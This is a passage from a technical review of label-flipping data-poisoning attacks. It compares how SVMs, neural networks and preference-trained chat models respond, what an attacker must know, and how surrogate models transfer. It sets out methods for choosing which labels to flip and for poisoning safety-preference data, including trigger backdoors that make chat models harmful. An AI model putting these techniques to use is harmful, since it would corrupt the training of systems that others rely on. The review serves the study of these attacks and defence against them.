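| alfa-cr | At least 100 updates | With 20% of labels flipped, almost 50% error, against barely 30% for the simple rules |
| alfa-tilt | One for each random boundary tried | Same as alfa-cr |
| Correlated clusters | At least about 10,000 | Same as alfa-cr, with the best results on some datasets |
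| Paudice and colleagues | 45,050 | Not compared |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | None | More damage than random flips; not compared with furthest-first |

Even the slowest of these attacks is practical against an SVM trained on a few hundred examples. To choose 10,000 flips among 50,000 labels, the method of Paudice and colleagues would take about 450 million retrainings, too many for any model that takes more than a moment to train. alfa needs far fewer retrainings, although each of its rounds becomes slower as the dataset grows.

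The advantage of choosing labels as a set seems to depend on how flexible the boundary is. Scattered distant flips can add up in a linear SVM without coordination, but a Gaussian-kernel SVM can isolate them by curving its boundary around them, so the attacker has to place enough wrong labels close together to outweigh the correct ones nearby. Ranking points by distance from the boundary doesn't show which distant points are close to each other. In the follow-up, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a non-linear kernel may even make an SVM less secure, because careful flips can bend its boundary more easily.

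### Where the chosen points lie

There is little evidence on how close the flipped points are to the decision boundary. Xiao and colleagues plotted the flips on two-feature data and observed that their four attacks generally produced clearer patterns than the simple rules, but they didn't report the points' distances from the boundary. Paudice and colleagues expect aggressive attacks such as theirs to flip points far from the boundary and designed a defence around that expectation, but they didn't measure the distances either.

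Judging by its formula, alfa favours points that were far from the clean boundary and that the new boundary has already passed, so it should choose whole regions more than isolated extremes. The rule of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi begins close to furthest-first selection in one simple case, two-class logistic regression that starts with all its weights at zero. The first update on correct labels then makes the weights proportional to −g, so the flips the rule prefers in that round are those with the largest margins after the update.

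Later in training, the two rules select different examples. Examples the model already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to g, so the gradient mostly reflects examples it still gets wrong or is unsure about. The most harmful flips are then roughly those on examples that resemble these hard cases and share their correct label. Some of these examples may lie near the boundary, but the gradient-based rule selects them for their direction and size in feature space, regardless of their margin.

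### Errors above 50%

In the 2012 experiment, furthest-first selection pushed error above 50% on three datasets (a9a, connect-4 and letter). With 200 training points, it reached 50% after flipping 18.8%, 8.7% and 14.1% of the labels, respectively, and the experiment continued until 30% were flipped. The extra flips went to points deep inside each class. When wrong labels outweigh right ones there, the SVM starts to learn the reversed classes, which the owner can detect with a few trusted labels.

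alfa held the error at 50% over the same range, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its allowance for the SVM's reaction. But nothing in alfa's objective penalises a complete reversal. If the budget covered every label, flipping them all would score very well, since a new SVM could fit the reversed labels as easily as the clean SVM fitted the correct ones. Another possible explanation is that alfa's flips made the SVM give nearly every input the same answer, which produces an error of 50% on a balanced test set. The paper doesn't report how the predictions were divided between the classes.

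An attacker who wants to make a binary classifier useless would have to aim for 50% accuracy, but an attack that maximises loss or error may push accuracy below that. An attack can also overshoot in this way with more than two classes. In one variant of their attack, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi steer a digit classifier towards labelling every digit as the next one up, with nine becoming zero. A classifier that learned this perfectly would have zero accuracy, but an owner who spotted the pattern could correct every answer by shifting it back one digit.

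## Whether the findings carry over to neural networks and preference data

An SVM's features are fixed before training, so a wrong label can only move the boundary. A neural network learns its own features, in the layers before the last one, from the same labels that the attacker alters. A wrong label can therefore change an example's features as well as the boundary. Whether the findings carry over to chat models is a further question, because developers train these models partly on people's choices between two answers, and an attacker can reverse those choices.

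### What a flip does when the features can change

With the usual loss, −ln p, changing an example's label from the right class y to a wrong class c changes the training gradient by

∇f_y − ∇f_c

where f_y and f_c are the network's scores for the two classes. The margin has dropped out, as it did in logistic regression. In a linear classifier, this vector consists of the example's features and stays the same throughout training. In a network, it depends on the current weights, so the push from a flip can grow, shrink or change direction as training goes on. A ranking made with the finished clean model may say little about the pushes at earlier stages.

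The last layer computes each score as w_k · h(x), where h(x) is the network's internal representation of the input. The push from a flip therefore has two parts. One moves the boundary by changing the last layer's weights in proportion to h(x), just as the push was proportional to x in logistic regression. The other changes the earlier layers, which moves h(x) itself towards the wrong class. Training can fit the wrong label through either change.

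Many owners take a network that somebody else has trained, keep its features and train only a new last layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues' dog-and-fish classifier was trained this way. The second part of the push then disappears, and the linear analysis applies again, with distances measured in the space of h(x). The simple model in which an attacker must flip 71% of the labels when starting with the nearest points, and 29% when starting with the furthest, also carries over to the logistic loss, because every example has the same weight, ½, when all scores are zero.

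### How a network memorises a wrong label

Suppose 20 nearly identical emails share one score a, which is positive for the right class, and the attacker has flipped one of their labels. Under the logistic loss, the 19 correct labels push the score up with a total weight of 19 · s(−a), where s is the logistic function, and the wrong label pushes it down with a weight of s(a). At a = 0 these weights are 9.5 and 0.5, so the score rises. They balance at a = ln 19, or about 2.9, where each is 0.95. At that score, the network classifies all 20 emails correctly, including the one with the wrong label.

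To lower the loss much further, the network has to learn some feature that separates the mislabelled email from the other 19. Large networks can usually do this if trained long enough, and they have then memorised the wrong label. Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, often prevents this. So does regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, because fitting such a narrow exception would increase the penalty.

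Neither precaution helps much if the attacker flips 11 of the 20 labels. The flipped and correct labels then balance at a = ln(9/11), or about −0.2, so the network learns the wrong class for the whole group without memorising anything. Early stopping may also end training at the wrong time if the attacker controls the source of the held-out labels.

The harm a memorised wrong label does depends on how many other predictions it affects. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example would memorise every flip, and 10% random flips would add about ten percentage points of error if the classes were well separated. If it used the majority label of the 15 nearest examples instead, flips would cause an error only when at least eight of those labels were wrong, which would happen in about one prediction in 30,000. A network can behave like either classifier, depending on its design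 and training.

Most networks start from random weights and train on the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same labels produce different boundaries. An attacker who ranks examples by distance from the boundary in one run may get a different ranking in the next, and a tester who compares single runs may mistake this variation for the effect of an attack.

### Falfa on tabular data

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapted alfa to neural networks in an attack called Falfa. Like alfa, Falfa alternates between training and choosing labels, but it starts from random flips. The attacker knows the training data and the network's design.

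For two classes, the benefit of flipping a label under the network's loss works out as

m − m′

with m and m′ again the margins under the clean and new models. An example whose margin falls from 4 to −1 has a benefit of 5, and one that falls from 0.5 to −0.5 has a benefit of 1. Chang and colleagues find the best labels with linear programming, but because every flip uses the same amount of the budget, sorting the examples by this number would give the same answer.

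Judging by the formula, the search could stall if the new network memorised its random wrong labels, because the margins of those examples would fall furthest and the attack would choose them again. This evidently didn't happen in the experiments, where the chosen flips did far more damage than random ones.

The tests used ten datasets with 455 to 1,600 training examples each. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and trained for up to 400 passes through the data. The table gives the percentage points of test accuracy lost when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, averaged over five repetitions. The alfa figures come from an SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

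| Dataset | Random flips | Falfa | alfa, on an SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 1.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Phoneme | 3.5 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Ringnorm | 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| CMC | −0.2 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Yeast | −0.2 | 2.3 | 10.4 |
| Average of all ten | 1.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Falfa did nearly eight times as much damage as random flips on average, so choosing which labels to flip as a set works on small networks too. Random flips did little damage, which suggests that these networks averaged over neighbouring examples more than they copied individual labels. Training accuracy on the altered labels fell along with test accuracy as random flips increased, but it held steady with Falfa's flips, which makes sense if those flips form a pattern that a network can learn.

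Results varied widely between repetitions. On Yeast, where the clean classifiers averaged only 65.8% accuracy, the accuracy loss from Falfa had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, twice the average loss. The comparison with alfa is also imprecise because the two attacks were tested on different classifiers. Chang and colleagues didn't test nearest-first or furthest-first selection, so their results don't show whether closeness to the boundary made a flip more or less harmful.

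### Larger networks and unselected flips

The fixed relabelling rule that barely affected a ResNet-18 in Lu and colleagues' experiments had even less effect on networks that read handwritten digits. The last column shows their main attack for comparison, which adds the same number of examples (3% of the training set) but alters the images and keeps the labels correct.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Points lost to wrong labels | Points lost to altered images |
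|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

On a test set of 10,000 digits, 0.01 percentage points is a single image. Lu and colleagues don't report how much the wrong-label result varied over repeated runs, so that figure is indistinguishable from no effect. They conclude that networks appear robust to label flips, but they tested only one crude way of choosing the labels, and the last column shows that the same networks are not robust to poisoning in general.

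Adding examples is also a slightly different attack from changing existing labels. If the added images were copies of training images, as they are at the start of the main attack, the originals stayed in the set with their correct labels. A network can't memorise two labels for the same image, so at most its prediction for that image becomes uncertain.

In Bhargava and Stamp's malware comparison, the small, fully connected network resisted random flips better than some of the other networks. The convolutional network's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of flips, much as the random forest's did, and MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, did only slightly better. Memorisation may explain the proportional decline, since copying individual labels would produce one, but Bhargava and Stamp didn't test for it.

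The difference in fragility may also come from the inputs. The fully connected network received statistics on how often each program used different machine instructions, while the two image-based networks received the first 4,096 instructions arranged as a 64 × 64 picture. That is an odd way to represent a program, and it may have made those networks learn weaker features. The experiment therefore can't show that convolutional networks are inherently more fragile.

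None of these three experiments flipped the points nearest the boundary. Paracha and colleagues flipped points far from the boundary for a small network, but did not compare the results with random flips. So none of the four experiments on networks that learn their own features tested the ranking of selection rules found on SVMs in 2012.

### The margin of a preference

To make a chat model more helpful or less harmful, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They can use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score called a reward, and then train the chat model to earn high rewards. A preference flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers and leaves the text alone. The margin of a pair is

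m = r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)

and the training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), as in logistic regression. The decision boundary consists of the pairs whose two answers have equal rewards.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a preference pair behaves like a single example whose features are the differences between the two answers' features. The model has no intercept, because swapping the answers must reverse the prediction. Its decision boundary can therefore rotate but not shift, which rules out the one-sided attack that pushes an ordinary classifier's boundary into the spam region.

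Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs directly. It uses β · ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) as the reward, where π(answer) is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π_ref(answer) is its probability under the model before this training, and β is a hyperparameter. With β = 0.1, a pair has a margin of 0.14 if training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. Before training, the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero. Ranking pairs by margin therefore requires a trained model.

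*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* showed that in DPO with fixed features, flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by a constant vector, β · v, regardless of the margin. The paper also derives an equivalent result for reward models with a linear reward. In DPO on a general network, the shift depends on the current parameters, so the difference between fixed and learned features matters for preference data as it does for ordinary classification.

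### Selected preference flips on fixed features

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai compared three ways of choosing which preferences to flip. They used 160,000 training pairs from a public collection of Reddit preferences. A small language model turned each answer into 384 fixed features, and DPO trained only a linear score on those features. Each attack swapped the answers in 30% of the pairs, or 48,000.

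For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, the attacked model and the clean model assigned probabilities to the same 100 candidate answers. The attacked model's drift from the clean one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, averaged over the prompts. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

| How the attacker chose the pairs | Drift from the clean model |
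|---|---|
| At random | 0.041 |
| Largest feature difference first | 0.155 |
| To steer training towards a chosen target | 0.289 |

Choosing the pairs with the longest v caused nearly four times as much drift as choosing pairs at random, and the targeted search caused seven times as much. The search's target was as far from the starting point as the clean solution but in the opposite direction, so this attack was meant to undo everything the preferences taught, and it installed no backdoor. Yang, Xu and Lai describe the 30% budget as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice, and note that drift doesn't directly measure how good the answers are.

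Only 42% of the targeted flips were among the 30% of pairs with the largest feature differences, compared with about 30% expected from random selection. Large differences helped, but the flips also had to agree in direction, as in the coordinated attacks on SVMs.

Ranking pairs by the length of their feature difference v differs from furthest-first selection. With fixed features, the margin is β times the inner product of v and the change in the parameters during training. If a long v is at right angles to that change, the margin is zero and the pair lies on the boundary, even though flipping it changes the gradient a lot. A short v always gives a small margin, so nearest-first selection would collect every pair whose two answers are nearly the same, and flipping those hardly changes the gradient. This is a reason to expect nearest-first selection to do badly on preference data, but Yang,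 Xu and Lai didn't test it.

In their experiments, regularisation that penalised moving away from the starting parameters cut the drift under the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.130, with the same wrong labels in the training set. But the penalty also keeps the model away from the clean solution when nobody attacks.

### Selected preference flips on chat models

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested selected flips on full chat models with about seven billion parameters. They used DPO on 42,537 pairs in which people had preferred the less harmful answer, and trained small add-on matrices inside each model instead of all its weights. The features could therefore change, though less freely than in training from scratch. To choose which pairs to flip, they trained a clean model, ranked the pairs by a score computed from it,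 and flipped the highest-ranked ones. They used a clean reward model and GPT-4 to judge the attacked model's answers to 200 prompts, with GPT-4 rating harmfulness from 1 to 5.

With no trigger in the prompts, flipping 25% of the preference pairs, selected by score, made Mistral 7B about as harmful as flipping 50% at random. When half the pairs are flipped at random, the labels carry no information about which answers people prefer, so the selected flips cancelled the benefit of the safety training with half as many flips.

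The attack's relation to the boundary depends on which score it used to rank the pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues write that they ranked pairs by implicit reward margin, highest first, which selects the pairs furthest from the boundary first. But their gradient formula uses the same name for a quantity that is highest when the clean model ranks the pair wrongly, and ranking by that quantity would put the most negative margins first.

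A finding about reward models favours the first reading. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model significantly worse on test data, and flipping their labels improved its accuracy on validation data. Many of those labels must already have been wrong. If Pathmanathan and colleagues had flipped the pairs with the most negative margins, they would probably have corrected many errors too, and their attack would have been weaker than random flips, when in fact it was twice as efficient.

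The ratio of 25% to 50% is also close to the linear model's prediction of 29% to 50% for furthest-first and random selection. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison is coarse and involves only one chat model. The experiment supports choosing confidently ranked pairs over random ones, but it had no nearest-first condition, so it does not show how pairs near the boundary would compare.

The paper's best-known figure, that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough, comes from a backdoor attack, in which the attacker also adds a trigger to the prompts of the flipped pairs. Even random flips with a trigger worked much better than selected flips without one. Without a trigger, the attacker needs to poison 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues regard as impractical.

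Their backdoor tests do give some evidence on training length and regularisation. When a random 4% of the pairs were poisoned, the average harmfulness rating of Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts rose from 2.45 after two passes through the data to 3.43 after five. A lower β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, also made the attack more effective. These tests don't show whether untargeted flips respond the same way.

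An attacker can also select preference pairs by topic, regardless of where they lie relative to the decision boundary. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a targeted attack that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and swaps some or all of them, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

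## How much the attacker must know about the model and its training

Most of the SVM attacks described so far assume the attacker knows the training data, the features, the kernel and the value of C. Outsiders seldom know all four. Lu and colleagues classify untargeted attacks by what the attacker has. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training and test data, the model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker lacks the test data, and a training-data-only attacker has only the training data. Lu and colleagues put simple label flipping in the last group and describe existing attacks of that kind as weak. Their scheme leaves out mixed cases, such as a labelling firm that has the data and can guess the model type but not its settings.

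### What each kind of knowledge is for

Random selection requires only the correct label of each example the attacker can relabel. Nearest-first and furthest-first selection also require a decision boundary to measure distance from, and attacks that choose flips as a set require predicting how those flips will change the trained model.

| Missing knowledge | What the attacker can't do | What can stand in for it |
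|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tell how many correct labels the wrong ones must outweigh | The part within reach, or similar data from elsewhere |
| Features | Measure distances as the victim model does | A public feature extractor, or features guessed from the raw inputs |
| Model type | Tell whether scattered flips will add up or stay local | A linear model, or several models of different types |
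| Hyperparameters | Predict how closely training will fit a wrong label | Values tuned on the attacker's own data |
| Training procedure | Predict whether a network will memorise the flips | Several training runs with different random starting points |

An attacker who sees only part of the training data can flip too few labels to reverse a majority. Suppose the attacker sees 20 similar emails and flips the labels of 11, which reverses the majority among those 20. If the owner has 40 more emails like them, only 11 of the 60 labels are wrong, and a classifier that averages over the group will still learn the right class.

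Hyperparameters are hard to copy because many owners tune them. If the owner chooses C by cross-validation after the attack, the altered labels may lead to a different value than the clean data would. The attacker can allow for this by repeating the tuning for every candidate set of flips, but this multiplies the number of training runs.

The rest of the training procedure matters little for an SVM, since any good solver finds nearly the same boundary. For a neural network, it affects how many flipped labels the network memorises and where its boundary lies.

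### Choosing flips against a surrogate

An attacker who can't copy the victim model can work with a surrogate in four steps:

1. Collect the training examples within reach, or similar ones, and compute plausible features.
2. Train the surrogate on the correct labels.
3. Choose flips by ranking the examples or searching for a harmful set, and retrain the surrogate to check the damage.
4. Submit the altered labels, on which the owner then trains the victim model.

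Flips chosen using a surrogate model transfer if they also harm the victim model. To measure this, a researcher trains the victim on the same altered labels and tests it on correctly labelled inputs. The damage to the surrogate is only an estimate of the damage to the victim. An attack that transfers poorly may still do some harm, because even a badly chosen flip adds a wrong label to the training data.

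Flips should transfer best when the two classifiers have similar boundaries, use the features in similar ways and have similar regularisation. There is reason to expect transfer between linear classifiers on the same features even if their training losses differ, because a flip pushes the weights in the direction of y·x under the squared loss, (1 − y·f(x))², the logistic loss and the hinge loss, and only the size of the push differs. Flips whose effects add up in a linear model may not combine this way in an SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

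Suppose the attacker in the six-email example can't see the exclamation marks. A surrogate trained on links alone puts the boundary at three links. The spam at (7, 5) is furthest from that boundary, while (6, 8) is furthest from the real filter's. Flipping (7, 5) turns the real filter's boundary by 68 degrees, to 7 × exclamation marks − 3 × links = 26, compared with 77 degrees for flipping (6, 8). The filter misclassifies two of the six emails either way. The mistake makes little difference because the emails with many links also have many exclamation marks. If the filter relied mainly on something unrelated to links, ranking emails by distance from the surrogate's boundary could be worthless.

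Regularisation affects transfer because it limits how closely a classifier fits individual examples. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which poisoning designed on a surrogate did great damage to victims of similar complexity. That earlier work also found that strongly regularised classifiers learn smoother functions, which are harder to attack. In the 2021 paper's own tests on linear classifiers, raising C from 1 to 100, which weakens the regularisation, made the victims more vulnerable. These attacks added new examples with altered features, so the findings are only indirect evidence that regularisation has the same effect on label flips.

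### Five surrogates and eight victims

In 2017, Zhao, An and colleagues, in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, tested how well label flips transfer between types of model. Their attack, projected gradient ascent, begins with a target classifier. For an untargeted attack, the target is the classifier that training would produce if every label were wrong. The attacker tries to turn the victim's weight vector w towards the target's weight vector w* by maximising the cosine of the angle between them:

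U = (w · w*) / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

The attack starts by giving each training label a random number between 0 and 1. In every round, it raises the numbers of the labels whose flips should increase U and lowers the others. It then scales the numbers to fit the flip budget, flips the labels with the highest numbers and retrains the classifier. Zhao and colleagues ran the attack 50 times and kept the best result.

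To estimate how label i affects the weights, the attack uses αᵢ xᵢ, where αᵢ is the example's weight in the current classifier. In an SVM, αᵢ is zero for a reserve vector, so the estimate misses the influence of distant examples, as it does in alfa-cr. The random start partly compensates, because a distant example whose label it flips usually becomes a support vector after retraining.

Against an SVM whose type the attacker knew, the attack did much more damage than alfa or the best of 50 sets of random flips. On the W8a dataset, it reduced accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels. An accuracy that far below 50% is consistent with the attack's aim of reversing the classifier.

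The paper also plots the chosen flips on 100 artificial points with two features. The attacker wanted a particular boundary, and 20 flips brought all five types of model very close to it. The flipped points were much the same for every type, and most were far from the centre of the data. Such points may be far from the boundary or far along it, so this only partly supports furthest-first selection.

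For the transfer test, Zhao and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the Australian (690 examples), Spambase (4,601) and Skin (5,000) datasets. The table gives the victim's error in per cent on each dataset, in that order.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | Gaussian SVM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 60, 55, 44 | 45, 53, 41 | 58, 52, 42 | 37, 38, 41 | 51, 45, 42 | 61, 65, 44 |
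| Logistic regression | 45, 46, 43 | 47, 52, 41 | 52, 52, 43 | 41, 37, 39 | 51, 33, 22 | 67, 67, 44 |
| Least-squares SVM | 47, 47, 54 | 46, 50, 48 | 75, 50, 49 | 37, 37, 50 | 36, 34, 54 | 67, 64, 54 |
| Polynomial SVM | 33, 26, 10 | 32, 27, 40 | 45, 26, 31 | 47, 24, 48 | 48, 26, 23 | 57, 39, 55 |
| Gaussian SVM | 18, 17, 6 | 22, 19, 10 | 31, 18, 12 | 33, 16, 9 | 45, 46, 62 | 52, 22, 42 |

Flips chosen on a linear surrogate (the first three rows) raised the average error to 50% for linear victims and 41% for Gaussian SVMs. Flips chosen on a Gaussian SVM raised it to 51% for other Gaussian SVMs but only 17% for linear victims. Transfer was worst on Skin, where flips that gave a Gaussian SVM an error of 62% gave a linear SVM an error of only 6%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that linear models make better surrogates than non-linear ones.

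A likely explanation is that flips can damage a Gaussian SVM region by region. Flips that reverse several separate regions may push a linear boundary in conflicting directions and mostly cancel out. Flips that rotate a linear boundary follow one broad pattern, which a more flexible model can also learn. This doesn't explain why, on Skin, the flips chosen on a polynomial SVM gave logistic regression an error of 40% but a linear SVM only 10%, although both models are linear.

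Flips can also transfer poorly because the attack chose them badly. On Spambase, flips chosen on a polynomial SVM raised another polynomial SVM's error to only 24%, while flips chosen on a linear SVM raised it to 38%. The search evidently failed to find the best flips for the polynomial model, so the weak effect of those flips on other victims doesn't show that polynomial surrogates are bad in principle.

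The table has no row for random flips, so the middling figures are hard to interpret, because flipping 30% of the labels at random might have done much of the same damage. The errors also appear to be measured on the training examples, scored against their correct labels. If so, a model that memorised every altered label would have an error of exactly 30%, whatever its error on new inputs. The k-nearest-neighbours victim model, which the table omits, had an error between 29% and 31% in 14 of 15 tests. Decision trees, also omitted, had errors from 24% to 38%. Memorisation probably explains these results, and it may explain some of the Gaussian SVM's errors of around 30%.

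### Removing one kind of knowledge at a time

A surrogate can differ from the victim in more than model type. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker along four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the features the attacker can modify). They then weaken the attacker along one dimension at a time. A label-flipping attacker modifies no features, so the nearest equivalent of leverage is the share of labels the attacker can change.

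The poisoning attack StingRay adds correctly labelled examples with altered features, rather than flipping labels, so that the victim misclassifies one chosen input. The table shows how often it succeeded against a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps. The surrogate column gives the success rate the attacker saw on the surrogate, and the victim column gives the actual rate when the attacker launched only the attacks that had worked on the surrogate.

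| What the attacker had | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| A different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Default hyperparameters | 38% | 35% |
| 10% of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| 8,514 similar apps, none from the training set | 53% | 21% |
| 43,865 similar apps, none from the training set | 36% | 29% |

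Missing features weakened this attack by far the most, followed by missing data. The attacker with the fewest features also had the highest apparent success rate, because the surrogate was easy to attack but a poor copy of the victim. Damage to a surrogate is therefore weak evidence of damage to the victim, especially if the attacker built the surrogate from very little information.

The result was different for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 70% of targets with full knowledge, and on 63% and 71% when the surrogate was given only the central part of each image. Perhaps the centre contains most of what the network needs to recognise the object. Success fell to 65% when the surrogate had fewer layers and to 67% when its layers were narrower.

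Even when the attacker had full knowledge, the image attack succeeded more often on the attacker's copy of the model (78%) than on the victim's. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the software, which changed the order of the training examples, so an attacker who knew the whole procedure could still get a different network.

A label-flipping attacker probably needs to know less about the features than these findings suggest. StingRay has to make particular features misleading, so it may fail if the victim relies on other features. A flipped label applies to the whole example, including features the attacker has never seen. An attacker who doesn't know some of the features may choose worse points to flip, but the flipped labels are still wrong for the victim. This is an inference from how the attacks work, since Suciu and colleagues didn't test label flips.

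Under the framework, an owner may still be able to hide features. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies often keep some features secret, while many of the algorithms they use are public. A labelling firm may see the raw inputs but not the reputation scores or usage records that the owner adds later.

### Evidence from a backdoor made of flipped labels

The most detailed evidence on label flips chosen with a mismatched surrogate comes from FLIP, the backdoor attack that Dey and Islam reproduced. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) designed it in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* to make a network classify trucks as deer when the image contains a trigger. Its results show what a surrogate needs to capture to create this kind of backdoor, not to raise overall test error.

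The attacker first trains a surrogate model on images that contain the trigger and are labelled "deer", saving its parameters at many points during training. The attacker then searches for labels for the clean images that would make each training step resemble the surrogate's corresponding step. During this search, a label can be a mixture of classes. Finally, the attacker flips the labels in which a wrong class most outweighs the right one.

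The table gives the share of truck images containing the trigger that the victim's model classified as deer after the attacker flipped 1,000 training labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10. ResNet-32, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are image networks of different designs. The attacker's and victim's models are both ResNet-32 unless noted otherwise.

| Surrogate and victim | Success |
|---|---|
| Same design, optimiser and data | 99.4% |
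| ResNet-18 surrogate, ResNet-32 victim | 92.9% |
| ResNet-32 surrogate, ResNet-18 victim | 86.9% |
| ResNet-18 for both | 81.2% |
| ResNet-32 surrogate, VGG-19 victim | 47.5% |
| VGG-19 for both | 48.0% |
| Different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights | 97.5% |
| Attacker has 80% of the training images | 96.6% |
| Attacker has 60% | 85.5% |
| Attacker has 40% | 62.5% |
| Attacker has 20% | 15.7% |
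| No surrogate: random trucks labelled "deer" | 16.2% |

Designing the labels on the victim's own architecture did not always work best. Labels designed on a ResNet-32 worked better against a ResNet-18 than labels designed on a ResNet-18 did. VGG-19 was hard to attack with either surrogate, so the victim, rather than the mismatch, explains the low success rate there. The difference was larger when the victim was a pretrained vision transformer, another type of image network, and the owner trained only its last layer. In that case, labels designed on a ResNet-32 succeeded on 31.1% of triggered trucks.

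Knowledge of the training images mattered much more. With only 20% of them, the attack did no better than flipping the labels of random trucks. Jha and colleagues conclude that the attack is more sensitive to knowledge of the data than to knowledge of the model's design, its starting point or the order of the examples. But this test may mix two effects, because an attacker with 20% of the images has a less accurate surrogate and also only 10,000 images from which to choose flips. Varying the surrogate's training data separately from the set of images available to flip would show which matters more.

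The attacker didn't need to know the victim's random starting point. In a separate set of runs, labels designed with one surrogate succeeded on 98.0% of triggered trucks, and labels designed with 50 succeeded on 99.6%. The surrogate also didn't need to train as long as the victim, which made 200 passes through the data. Success was 12.1% when the surrogate still had random weights, 85.0% when it trained for one pass, and 98.0% when it trained for five.

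The same 1,000 flips reduced the victim's accuracy on ordinary images by only 1.7 percentage points. A backdoor may transfer well because the surrogate and the victim must learn the same new association between the trigger and a class. An untargeted attacker has to disrupt what the victim learns from ordinary images, and that may depend more on the victim's design. FLIP supports using a surrogate of a different design, but it doesn't show that untargeted flips would transfer equally well.

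### Choosing flips without a model of the victim

An attacker can also do without a surrogate's boundary. The attack in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) needs the features and labels but no knowledge of what the owner will train. It summarises the training data as a set of central points, each with a class, and assigns each example to the cluster around its nearest central point.

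The attacker then flips just over half the labels in a cluster, all to the cluster's least common class, which reverses the majority. The attacker starts with the clusters that need the fewest flips and continues until the budget is used up. The wrong labels agree within each cluster, while furthest-first selection may scatter them.

Measured against the correct training labels, two flips in a pure cluster of three examples cause three errors, or 1.5 per flip, while 51 flips in a pure cluster of 101 cause 101 errors, or nearly two per flip. Small clusters therefore yield fewer errors per flip, but an attacker who can make only a few flips can still corrupt them. Tavallali and colleagues also prove that the attack can cause at most two errors per flip, the same ceiling as in the example with 11 votes in each cell. The proof assumes that the victim is a classifier based on the same fixed clusters.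 The abstract's claim that the attack can increase the error "up to two times" refers to this ceiling, not to a measured gain over other attacks.

The experiments compared the attack with random flips and with flips of low-confidence examples. To flip low-confidence examples, the attacker found them with a surrogate forest or an ensemble of boosted trees and changed each label to the second most likely class. This is close to nearest-first selection with a surrogate. The victims were eight types of model, including decision trees, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, but no neural networks. The datasets were MNIST, images of clothing, pen-written digits and satellite data.

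Tavallali and colleagues compared the attacks by the lowest test error that any victim achieved under each one. The cluster attack matched or beat every other attack on every dataset, but they report this only in graphs and give no average gain. The cluster attack's advantage can't come entirely from its choice of examples, because it and the low-confidence attack also assigned different wrong classes.

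The cluster attack also had more data than the victims in the main tests on three of the four datasets, finding its clusters using 80% of the data while the victims trained on 20%. Tavallali and colleagues add that it still raised the error significantly when it used the same share of the data as the victims. The attack may not need the victim's model, but it does need features that group the examples roughly as the victim does.

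Cinà and colleagues describe another attack on linear models that needs neither a model nor the original training set. It uses similar data to find where one class is densest and adds new points there with another class's label. On pairs of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 classes, it did about as much damage as far slower attacks that solve the full two-level problem, and sometimes more. A label-flipping attacker could try flipping existing examples in the densest part of each class. These typical examples may be neither the nearest to the boundary nor the furthest from it.

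### Whether nearest-first selection needs better knowledge

None of these studies compared nearest-first and furthest-first selection using both accurate and inaccurate surrogates, so we have to infer how surrogate accuracy affects each rule from the way the rule works.

An inaccurate surrogate should make it harder to find points that are really near the victim's boundary. Suppose its distance estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5. A point that seems to be 0.1 away could be 0.6 away, six times as far. A point that seems to be 4 away is at least 3.5 away, so it still has most of the effect the attacker wanted. In this sense, selecting the nearest points first needs more precise knowledge than selecting distant ones.

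But choosing the wrong points may not reduce the damage. The simple model of a linear SVM used earlier can show this. If the surrogate ranks a share r of the examples at random and the rest correctly, nearest-first selection must flip a share b of the labels, where

(1 − r) · b² + r · b = ½

Furthest-first selection replaces b² with 2b − b². The results are:

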